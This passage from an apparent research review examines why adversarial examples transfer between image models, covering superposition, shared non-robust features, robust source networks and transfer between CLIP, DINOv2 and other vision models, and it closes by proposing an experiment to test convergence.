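| Independent | Varies widely | 5% |
| Occurs in pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
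| Overlaps between neighbouring classes in a ring | Nearly identical | 98% |

When a network had as many hidden neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition can therefore be enough to make these networks vulnerable, and adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly.

These results do not separate superposition from the simpler explanation that the networks compute similar functions. The toy network computes $z = W_d W_e x$, where $W_e$ compresses the input and $W_d$ turns the hidden activations into class scores. If $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the rows of $W_d$ for classes $j$ and $k$, the most effective perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ is

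$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

This is the difference between two rows of $W_d W_e$, and that product alone determines the network's output for every input. Any two of these networks with the same outputs therefore have the same best attack, however they arrange their features. Superposition may explain why the networks came to compute similar or different functions, but those functions determine whether the attack transfers.

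Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the effect in both directions in a different toy network, which compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the network stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. When they trained the network to resist attacks, it stored fewer features. Interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network they examined as in its robust counterpart. They did not test whether adversarial examples made for one network fooled another.

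#### Real networks

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on ordinary images, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. They used the interference between classes in this layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the correct one and the attacker's target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Interference between classes was similar across random seeds, as transfer would require, but these tests did not measure how often attacks transfer.

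The prediction worked best in networks that classified badly. The version with two neurons was 58.7 per cent accurate, compared with 89.3 per cent for the version with ten. But networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that such a network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Nobody can directly count the features in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. Among ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many latents as unaltered images did, which is consistent with attacks exploiting interference. But the non-robust-feature account could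 also explain the better reconstruction, because a network that doesn't use fragile features has fewer features for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

The evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples to transfer comes from toy networks. In real networks, there is evidence that interference between features shapes attacks and that this interference is similar across training seeds, but the claim that this similarity makes attacks transfer is an inference.

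### The same function with different internal coordinates

Transfer may not require similar representations at all. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, describe two networks that compute exactly the same function from different internal vectors. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ entries and computes its output as a weighted sum:

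$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second uses an invertible matrix $Q$ to change the coordinates, and adjusts its output weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

Any perturbation $\delta$ of the input has the same effect on both networks, because the two changes cancel:

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = (Q^\top w) \cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot \phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

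Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector $d$ directly to the internal representation. The output of the first network changes by $w \cdot d$, and that of the second by

$$(Q^\top w) \cdot d = w \cdot (Qd)$$

A network that computes $w \cdot x$ and one that computes $w \cdot Qx$, where $Q$ is a rotation, generally respond differently to the same perturbation. For example, let $w = (1, 0)$ and let $Q$ be a rotation by 90 degrees. Adding $d = (0.1, 0)$ to the input changes the first network's output by 0.1. The second network rotates $d$ to $Qd = (0, 0.1)$, which is orthogonal to $w$, so its output does not change.

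For a limited length of $d$, the attack that changes the first network's output most points in the direction of $w$. The relative effect on the second network is then

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack helps the second network as often as it harms it. The average size of the effect is

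$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 512 neurons, the average $|R|$ is 0.035, so the attack keeps about 3.5 per cent of its original effect on average. By this formula, the average falls as the inverse square root of the number of dimensions, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially. The probability of a strong effect does fall exponentially, and at 512 neurons the chance that $|R|$ reaches 0.2 is less than one in ten thousand.

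Whether these two networks have "the same representation" depends on the measure. Their CCA score is perfect because CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps, and a linear layer could stitch them together without loss. If $Q$ is a rotation, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are perfect too, and only a comparison of individual coordinates shows a difference. That difference stops the internal attack from transferring, but an attacker who knew $Q$ could add $Q^{-1}d$ to the second network instead and produce the full effect. The failure of an internal attack is therefore not evidence that two networks hold different information.

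#### A test on image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and all were about 95 per cent accurate. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify them all as a chosen second class. They optimised the perturbation on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on networks they had not used to optimise it.

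Attacks that perturbed the images worked about as well on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Attacks that perturbed the activations of a hidden layer still fooled the source networks but were much less successful on new ones. Using more source networks did not seem to help. Perturbations of the earliest layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

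This fits the toy model, but the image perturbations may have been large. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit, 0.25, would be about eight times the one Nakkiran used. Perturbations of that size could contain visible features of the chosen class, which any competent classifier should recognise. The experiment shows a clear difference between the two kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence about why perturbations too small to see would transfer.

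In language models as well, attacks on internal vectors transferred only between models with closely aligned representations, such as fine-tuned versions of one model.

#### Why would the functions be similar?

Two networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. Real networks are trained to match the labels on ordinary images, but nothing in ordinary training makes them agree on adversarial ones. Nakkiran's ResNet-18s gave very different outputs on images that he had altered only slightly, so similar accuracy does not guarantee that networks compute similar functions on adversarial images.

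Similar functions therefore only partly explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Shared non-robust features could explain why the functions agree on some perturbed images, and superposition could explain why a small perturbation changes the output so much. These accounts are compatible and describe different stages of the process. Convergent learning is relevant mainly to the claim about features, because only that claim requires separately trained networks to learn the same things from their data.

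### Slightly robust source networks

If transfer depends on shared features, it should improve when the source relies more on features that other networks also use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found such an improvement with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even after an attack. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

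where $\varepsilon$ sets how large a perturbation the network learns to resist. They used ResNet-50s trained with different values of $\varepsilon$ as sources and made targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of examples to which each target network assigned the attacker's chosen label.

| Target network | Ordinary source ($\varepsilon = 0$) | Slightly robust source ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | More robust source ($\varepsilon = 1$) |
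|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |

Making the source network slightly robust improved transfer to all of these targets and to CLIP, which has a different training objective. For convolutional networks, the success rate peaked at about $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged.

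They also tested directly whether the networks had features in common. They altered one photograph until the source's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a second photograph, then measured whether the target's last hidden layer also represented the altered photograph and the second one similarly. With VGG-16 as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.333 for an ordinary source, 0.528 for a source with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 0.333 again at $\varepsilon = 5$. With the vision transformer as the target, the values were 0.066, 0.195 and 0.086. The changes are more informative than the levels, since even unrelated photographs can have a high cosine similarity in a network whose activations are mostly positive.

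Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks share few features, even when attacks transfer between them. A handful of shared, very fragile features could be enough to change the label. This matches the finding that only a minority of neurons recur across networks, and it means a high transfer rate is poor evidence that two representations are similar overall.

Slightly robust networks, by contrast, seem to share features with every network tested. But adversarial training could also make it easier to craft general attacks on the source network, for example by smoothing its gradients so that the attack exploits fewer of its peculiarities. The comparison of hidden layers does not rule this out, because it too relies on perturbations optimised on the source.

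### Adversarial transfer and transfer learning

In transfer learning, researchers train a network on one task and reuse what it has learned for another. Springer and colleagues cite evidence that slightly robust networks are also better starting points for transfer learning, and speculate that this is again because their features are useful to many networks.

Liang and colleagues (2021) studied the connection between adversarial transfer and this transfer of knowledge. Gu and colleagues describe two measures from that work. One compares how far a perturbation made for the source moves the target's output with how far a perturbation made for the target itself moves it:

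$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\ell\big(f_t(x),\, f_t(x+\delta_s)\big)}{\ell\big(f_t(x),\, f_t(x+\delta_t)\big)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the target, $\delta_s$ and $\delta_t$ are the perturbations made for the source and the target, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. If $\delta_t$ changes the target's output by 4 and $\delta_s$ changes it by 1, $\alpha_1$ is 0.25.

The other measure, $\alpha_2$, concerns direction. It takes the direction in which a perturbation made for the source moves each network's output, and checks whether the two directions are related consistently across inputs:

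$$\alpha_2 = \Big\| \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat\Delta_s(x)\,\hat\Delta_t(x)^\top\big] \Big\|_F$$

where $\hat\Delta_s$ and $\hat\Delta_t$ are the changes in the source's and target's outputs, scaled to length 1. If the source's output always moves in one direction and the target's always in another, $\alpha_2$ is 1, even though the directions differ. If the target's output moves in directions unrelated to the source's and without any preferred direction of its own, $\alpha_2$ is close to 0. The fooling rate misses a consistent relation of this kind when the target's label does not change. Because $\alpha_2$ does not require the two outputs to stand for the same classes, it can also compare networks trained on different tasks.

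## Does convergence explain transfer between self-supervised and weakly supervised models?

DINOv2 and CLIP have different objectives and training sets, so transfer between them is harder to explain than transfer between two supervised classifiers. If shared features explain this transfer, it would be good evidence for convergent learning.

### Attacks between CLIP and DINOv2

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) reported transfer between these two kinds of model in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* and believed they were the first to observe it. Their attack, which needs no labels, alters a photograph to move the source model's representation as far as possible from the original, without changing any pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. The target models had linear probes that recognised breeds of cats and dogs. They included DINOv2 and SWAG, a weakly supervised model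 that learned from hashtags. The table gives each target's accuracy on the altered photographs.

| Source of the attack | DINOv2 (large) | SWAG (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| A smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| A smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP models and the smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |

CLIP models classified 86 to 94 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly without training on these breeds. Random noise of the same size had very little effect on them. DINOv2's accuracy under the CLIP attack was 41.0 per cent with a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of the linear probe, so the result does not depend on the probe.

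The evidence that attacks transfer from CLIP to DINOv2 is direct. In the opposite direction, from self-supervised to weakly supervised models, the clearest result is that an attack on DINOv2 alone reduced SWAG's accuracy to 14.7 per cent. Inkawhich and colleagues tested DINOv2 as a source for attacks on CLIP only alongside two CLIP models. Adding DINOv2 to those two lowered the average accuracy of other CLIP models from 7.9 to 4.0 per cent on pets and from 15.3 to 10.4 per cent on a hundred ImageNet classes, but adding a third CLIP model might have lowered it as much.

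Transfer between DINOv2 and SWAG was very uneven. The attack made for SWAG left DINOv2 at 70.3 per cent, whereas all three kinds of source reduced SWAG to between 10.6 and 14.7 per cent. Similarity measures such as CKA give the same score in both directions, so they cannot explain this difference. SWAG may simply be fragile, since an attack made for another SWAG model worked hardly better than one made for DINOv2.

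Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that transfer between such different models reflects "some amount of feature 'alignment'". They propose studying why it happens, which might extend the theory of convergent learning beyond supervised networks, and cite Li and colleagues' 2015 paper. They did not measure how similar the models' representations were, so convergence is their conjecture.

### Poor transfer on CIFAR-10

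*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also from 2023, suggests the opposite. It compares four ways of training on CIFAR-10: supervised classification, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Linear probes turned the last three into classifiers. Adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 4 out of 255 transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training objectives, even when a SimCLR network and a supervised one had the same architecture.

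To find out why, the researchers used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build two sets of altered images. One contained robust features, taken from a supervised network that had learned to resist attacks, and the other contained the non-robust features of an ordinary supervised network. The researchers then trained new models on these images by each of the four methods. For a training method $T$, the relative usefulness of the features is

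$$RU_T = \frac{\text{probe accuracy after training on the altered images}}{\text{probe accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

The usefulness across objectives is the lowest of the four values, which was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that mostly help the objective they came from. If so, different objectives may lead networks to similar robust features but not to similar non-robust features, which are the ones attacks exploit.

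The figure of 0.307 is the worst case, and the figure for SimCLR was 0.433. An ordinary SimCLR network in the same paper classified 78.5 per cent of images correctly, so 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The supervised network's non-robust features therefore remained somewhat useful under a different objective.

The researchers also extracted non-robust features from the other models. With features from SimCLR, a new SimCLR network reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, but a supervised network reached only 18.7 per cent and a masked autoencoder 10.1 per cent. The pattern was weaker with features from the masked autoencoder, where a new masked autoencoder reached 22.2 per cent and a SimCLR network 21.7 per cent.

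These models differed in more than their objectives. The supervised networks trained for 50 passes over the data and the SimCLR network for 2,000, while the masked autoencoder and the diffusion model each had its own architecture. SimCLR's augmentation may also matter, because distorting an image's colours could destroy a delicate pattern before the network can learn it.

### Tests with other models

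*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) found that architecture mattered more than the training objective. It compared a supervised ResNet-50 and two vision transformers of the same design, one trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and the other with labels. The attacks could change each pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by up to about 7.7 out of 255. The table shows each target's accuracy.

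| Source of the attack | DINO transformer | Supervised transformer | Supervised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.9% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| DINO transformer | 0.0% | 31.4% | 48.5% |
| Supervised transformer | 47.8% | 0.8% | 59.7% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 68.4% | 74.9% | 0.1% |

The attack on the supervised transformer lowered the DINO transformer's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the ResNet-50's by 16, although the ResNet-50 was trained with the same objective as the supervised transformer. The ResNet-50 also lost more accuracy to the attack on DINO than to the attack on the supervised transformer. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, attacks transferred well between architectures and poorly between objectives.

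*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks built using source models with different training. The targets were systems that use CLIP to label every pixel of a picture. One of these scored 46.2 out of 100 on unaltered pictures. An attack built using a CLIP transformer lowered the score to 4.2, while one built using a transformer of the same design, trained to classify ImageNet, lowered it to 24.4. Attacks therefore transferred better from the model trained on captions, but the attack built using the classifier still removed nearly half of the score.

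The two sources had also learned from different images, and the targets contain a CLIP network, which favours a CLIP source. In another test, Hu and colleagues used a CLIP network further trained on ImageNet classes. It was about as good a source as it was before this training, so a model's last training objective may matter less than what it learned earlier.

The largest comparison of self-supervised models showed the least transfer. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transferred between 18 vision transformers from seven families, including DINO, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders. They describe transfer as rare and without a clear pattern. It was more likely between different-sized models of the same family but still inconsistent, so a shared objective did not guarantee it.

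| Study | Source and target | Images | Largest change per pixel value | Goal | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | CLIP to DINOv2, DINOv2 to SWAG | Cats and dogs | 16/255 | Any wrong answer or rejection | Strong |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* | Between supervised, SimCLR, masked and diffusion models | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | Any wrong answer | Poor |
| Rando and colleagues | Between DINO and supervised models | ImageNet | 7.7/255 | Any wrong answer | Moderate |
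| Hu and colleagues | CLIP or an ImageNet classifier to systems built on CLIP | Everyday scenes | 8/255 | Any error | Strong from CLIP, moderate from the classifier |
| Pulfer and colleagues | Between 18 self-supervised models | ImageNet subset, everyday objects | 8/255 | Any error | Rare |

### Why the results conflict

Perturbation size is the simplest explanation. Inkawhich and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as those in the CIFAR-10 study, and larger perturbations transfer more easily. Pulfer and colleagues allowed changes of 8 out of 255 but also fixed the overall distortion at the equivalent of a root-mean-square change of about 2.6. The first large study of transfer on ImageNet had found that changes averaging less than 2 rarely transferred, even between supervised classifiers.

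Perturbations that small may exploit details of a single set of weights. Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 and then tested the altered images on versions of the same model that had received further training. Accuracy on these images was 0.2 per cent for the original model, but 92.4 per cent after they had trained all its weights further on ImageNet classes. Since an attack can fail on a further-trained version of the same model, its failure on a different model is weak evidence that the two models have different features.

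The main attack by Inkawhich and colleagues had to work on two source CLIP models at once and on resized versions of each image, so it could rely less on the peculiarities of one network. Pulfer and colleagues used only one source model at a time and report that their perturbations did not withstand resizing or flipping.

The aim of the attack also matters. The CIFAR-10 study measured the accuracy of a SimCLR network's classifier under several attacks. An attack on SimCLR's own training objective lowered accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. An attack that moved the representation away from the original, as Inkawhich and colleagues' attack does, lowered it to 33.2 per cent, and one aimed at classification lowered it to 0.8 per cent. The study's tests of transfer between training objectives used attacks on the classifiers, which may change the source model's answer without moving its representation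 far. Rando and colleagues saw something like this in DINO, where altered images stayed close to ordinary images of their true class. But Pulfer and colleagues also moved representations away from the original, and their attacks rarely transferred, so the attack's aim alone cannot explain the conflicting results.

Differences between the models are another possible explanation. CLIP and DINOv2 are far more capable than small networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they should be more alike if the Platonic representation hypothesis is right. But the 18 models that Pulfer and colleagues compared include large versions of DINOv2, which counts against this as a full explanation. Differences in the size and design of the attacks fit the results better, although none of these studies varied the attacks separately from the models.

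### Fragile targets

A high transfer rate can also mean that the target model is easy to fool. Researchers disagree about whether self-supervised models are more fragile than supervised ones. Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with two contrastive objectives, one with labels and one without, and found that the networks trained without labels were more fragile. When each pixel value could change by 1 out of 255, these networks classified 13.7 per cent of images correctly, compared with 24.3 per cent for the networks trained with labels. They attribute this to the classes being more spread out in networks trained without labels, which leaves many images close to a boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the answer.

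Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, reached a different conclusion with seven self-supervised ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The supervised network lost 55 per cent of its accuracy, averaged over many attacks. The seven self-supervised networks lost between 46 per cent (MoCo v3) and 57 per cent (SwAV), and five of them lost less than the supervised network. Three versions of MoCo, all with contrastive objectives, lost 71, 52 and 46 per cent. Details such as an extra prediction network or a larger batch may therefore affect robustness more than labels do.

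Researchers can use a simple control to separate fragility from shared features: add the perturbation made for one image to a different image, and give the result to the target. If the mismatched perturbations fool the target about as often as the matched ones, the target is sensitive to patterns of that general kind, and the transfer rate is only weak evidence of how the two models represent a particular image. However, some effective perturbations do not depend on the image. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports single perturbations that fool many CLIP models on many images. For those, the control would have to use perturbations made for unrelated models.

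### The argument from shared features

The case for convergence as the explanation can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. Self-supervised and weakly supervised models share features on natural images.
2. The perturbation acts on those shared features.
3. The two models respond alike to the perturbed image.

Therefore an attack made for one model also fools the other.

The first premise is partly true. DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP both have neurons that match neurons in the same image generators, but the share of such neurons shrinks as the models grow. When researchers trained CLIP and the original DINO on the same images, the two models still grouped images differently.

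The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Inkawhich and colleagues used a program that captions images from their CLIP representations. The attack occasionally changed the caption completely, so that a train became a "bunch of luggage". In most cases the object stayed the same and the caption gained words such as "fractals" or "painting". Some captions only became vaguer, as when a hamburger became a sandwich. These examples suggest that the attack often altered texture and style more than the object's identity. DINO groups images by colour and style more than CLIP does, so such changes might well affect both models. But the captions show only how CLIP represented a few images, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not apply the same test to DINOv2 in that study.

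Hu and colleagues noticed that different target systems often made the same mistake on an altered picture, such as detecting a person who was not there. This could mean that the perturbation had added features of a person that all the systems recognised. Hu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the object detectors, whose training data contains more people than any other class. Systems that share a default answer will agree whenever an attack confuses them.

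#### Identical on natural images, different beside them

The third premise does not follow from the first. Suppose that an image has only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ is 0 in every natural image. Two networks compute

$$f_A(x) = x_1 + 10x_2, \qquad f_B(x) = x_1 - 10x_2$$

and each outputs "dog" if the result is positive and "cat" if it is negative. On natural images both networks compute $x_1$. CKA, CCA and nearest-neighbour overlap are all perfect, and stitching the networks together costs nothing.

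Now take a dog with $x_1 = 0.5$ and let an attacker change each value by at most 0.1. Lowering both values by 0.1 gives

$$f_A = 0.5 - 0.1 - 1 = -0.6, \qquad f_B = 0.5 - 0.1 + 1 = 1.4$$

Network A now outputs "cat", while B's output has moved further from the boundary. An attack on B has to raise $x_2$, which moves A's output further from the boundary. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$, fooling A requires $0.5 + \delta_1 + 10\delta_2 < 0$ and fooling B requires $0.5 + \delta_1 - 10\delta_2 < 0$. Adding the two conditions gives $\delta_1 < -0.5$, a change more than five times the limit. The networks therefore share no adversarial example for this dog, even though they are perfectly similar on natural images.

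Ordinary training can produce such a pair. When gradient descent trains a linear network, every update to the weights is a weighted sum of the training images. Since $x_2$ is 0 in all of them, its weight keeps its random starting value, which may be positive in one network and negative in another. Weight decay would shrink this weight towards 0 in both networks and make them more robust. Real photographs leave the weights similar freedom. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and neighbouring values are so strongly related that there are many directions in which natural photographs hardly vary.

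One objection is that real networks are not this free, since adversarial examples do transfer between networks trained from different random seeds. Something must make these networks respond alike to slightly perturbed images as well as to natural ones, and it could be the training data. If $x_2$ were slightly positive for dogs and slightly negative for cats, training would push its weight upwards in both networks, and the same attack would fool both. This is a simple version of the explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues. But $x_2$ would vary so little on natural images that it would barely affect CKA. The features that produce transfer may therefore have little effect on the usual similarity measures.

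*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* points out that several theorems guarantee that self-supervised representations will be useful for classifying natural images, but that these theorems do not cover adversarial examples, which do not come from the natural distribution. Good linear-probe scores for both DINOv2 and CLIP are therefore compatible with either strong or weak transfer between them.

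The same paper shows that a shared representation does not guarantee that an attack will transfer. The researchers attacked one network through its classification loss and measured the effect on its contrastive loss, then did the reverse. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other, although both were computed from the same main network. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on both the representation and how later computation uses it.

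### Similarity on altered images

Measuring similarity directly on perturbed images could rescue the third premise, but it risks making the argument circular, since saying that two models respond alike to an adversarial example is close to saying that the example transfers. Similarity can explain transfer only if it is measured on inputs other than the adversarial examples whose transfer it is meant to predict.

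The existing measurements of this kind mostly compare supervised networks. In the stricter form of stitching, which uses artificial images that produce nearly the same response in one network as real images do, a SimCLR network agreed less with a supervised network than a second supervised network did. The two objectives therefore seem to produce partly different invariances, meaning differences between images that have little effect on a network's response. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues found that contrastive and supervised networks made similar errors on silhouettes, edge drawings and images with conflicting textures. People can see how these images differ from photographs, so agreement on them does not establish agreement on nearly invisible changes. Similarity on natural images cannot replace a test of such changes either, since it hardly predicted how Ding and colleagues' ResNets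 would respond to corrupted images.

Robust networks give the third premise more support. Springer and colleagues found that attacks made with slightly robust source networks transferred better, including to CLIP, and that the source and target then represented the altered images more similarly. The CIFAR-10 study fits this, since the robust features of a supervised network kept most of their usefulness under every other objective. Robust networks trained with different objectives may therefore be more alike than ordinary ones. But training on those features did not make the new networks robust. A SimCLR network trained this way classified only 0.23 per cent of images correctly under attack. Evidently, a network can share another network's robust features and still learn fragile ones of its own.

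### Other explanations for the transfer

**Common architecture.** The CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG models tested against one another were all vision transformers, which cut images into patches. This might make them sensitive to similar patterns, although their patches ranged from 14 to 32 pixels on a side. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked two CLIP transformers, the accuracy of other CLIP transformers on pets fell to between 3 and 6 per cent, and that of convolutional CLIP models fell to 11 and 20 per cent. DINOv2, a transformer trained with a different objective and different data, kept 38 per cent. Here, changing the architecture weakened the attack less than changing the objective and data together. Rando and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, so architecture probably contributes but cannot be the whole explanation.

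DINOv2 and CLIP both learned from very large collections of web images, which may contain many of the same pictures. This overlap could strengthen transfer between them, although Hu and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of web images from that of captions. In the CIFAR-10 study, all the models learned from the same images and their attacks still transferred poorly, so shared images are not sufficient for transfer, at least with small perturbations.

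Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, built 352 classifiers on 21 publicly available self-supervised networks. Attacks that used only the public network were often nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the finished classifier. Shared weights can explain why attacks on CLIP harm systems that contain a CLIP network, but not why attacks transfer from CLIP to DINOv2, which learned its weights separately.

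Adversarial attacks may transfer between these models because both rely on generic early features. The early layers of different networks tend to be similar whatever the objective, and some of that similarity exists before training. A perturbation that disturbs edge and texture detectors could therefore harm every later layer in both models. Hu and colleagues compared attacks on different layers. When the source was a CLIP transformer, disturbing a middle layer usually transferred better than disturbing the last one, as this explanation would predict. When the source was a convolutional CLIP network, the last layer worked better. If early features are responsible, the transfer would involve only shared features that nearly all image models have, and would not support the larger claim that capable models converge on the same representation of objects and scenes.

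**Disruption.** An untargeted attack may only need to make the image hard to recognise. In CLIP's representation, the most strongly altered images formed a separate cluster from the ordinary photographs. The altered photographs also registered as unfamiliar in DINOv2, where the linear probe gave 79 per cent of them a lower confidence score than 95 per cent of the unaltered photographs. This looks more like a loss of the original features than the addition of features from another class, but it is not decisive, because Inkawhich and colleagues designed the attack to make images look unfamiliar. Random noise of the same size did little harm to CLIP, so the disruption must at least have a particular structure to which several models are sensitive.

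Targeted attacks would be more informative, but very few have been tested across training objectives. The main exception is Springer and colleagues' work, in which targeted attacks on supervised networks transferred to CLIP. Inkawhich and colleagues tested targeted transfer only between CLIP models. They altered random noise until two CLIP models identified it as a chosen class. A third CLIP model, trained by a different organisation, assigned the chosen class to 78 per cent of these images for pet breeds and 94 per cent for 20 ImageNet classes. These rates are very unlikely to be due to chance, so CLIP models must share features specific to those classes. A similar result with DINOv2 as the source or the target would be much better evidence for convergence than the untargeted results.

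### An experiment that could decide

To test the explanation, researchers would need to vary only the objective and check whether similarity predicts targeted transfer. The comparison in which CLIP and DINO learned from the same 10 million captioned images is a good starting point. It could be extended to four objectives (DINO, SimCLR, CLIP and classification with labels taken from the captions), two architectures and five random seeds, for a total of 40 networks. All of them should be trained with the same images, augmentation and number of passes over the data.

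The researchers would then train a linear probe on each network with the same labelled photographs, so that an attacker can choose the same target class for every network. Because a probe may miss part of a representation, they should also use Springer and colleagues' comparison of hidden layers, which needs no classes. They should count only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack, and run the whole test with several perturbation limits, for example from 2 to 16 out of 255.

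With 40 networks there are 1,560 ordered pairs of source $s$ and target $t$. For each pair, let $T_{st}$ be the rate of targeted transfer, $N_{st}$ the calibrated similarity on natural images, and $P_{st}$ the similarity on images that carry perturbations made for some third network. A simple model of the results is

$$T_{st} = u_s + v_t + b\,N_{st} + c\,P_{st}$$

where $u_s$ stands for how well attacks on the source transfer in general and $v_t$ for how fragile the target is. Without these two terms, a fragile target such as SWAG would seem to share features with every source. Pairs that involve the same network are not independent, so the model should have to predict transfer for networks left out when fitting it.

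| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| $N_{st}$ predicts transfer, and the objective adds nothing further | Convergence on natural images can account for transfer between objectives |
| Only $P_{st}$ predicts transfer | The networks agree beside natural images for reasons that ordinary similarity scores miss |
| Pairs with the same objective transfer better even when both similarities are equal | Something tied to the objective matters besides the measured similarity |
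| $u_s$ and $v_t$ predict nearly everything | Transfer depends mainly on strong sources and fragile targets |

Even if $N_{st}$ correlates with transfer, a third factor could cause both. To test this, the researchers could train more DINO networks with an extra loss term that makes their representations of natural images more like those of a particular CLIP network. If convergence causes transfer, targeted attacks on these networks should transfer to that CLIP network more often than attacks on ordinary DINO networks do. This prediction could fail, as the thought experiment with two pixel values shows, because the extra term would not constrain how the networks respond to any other images.
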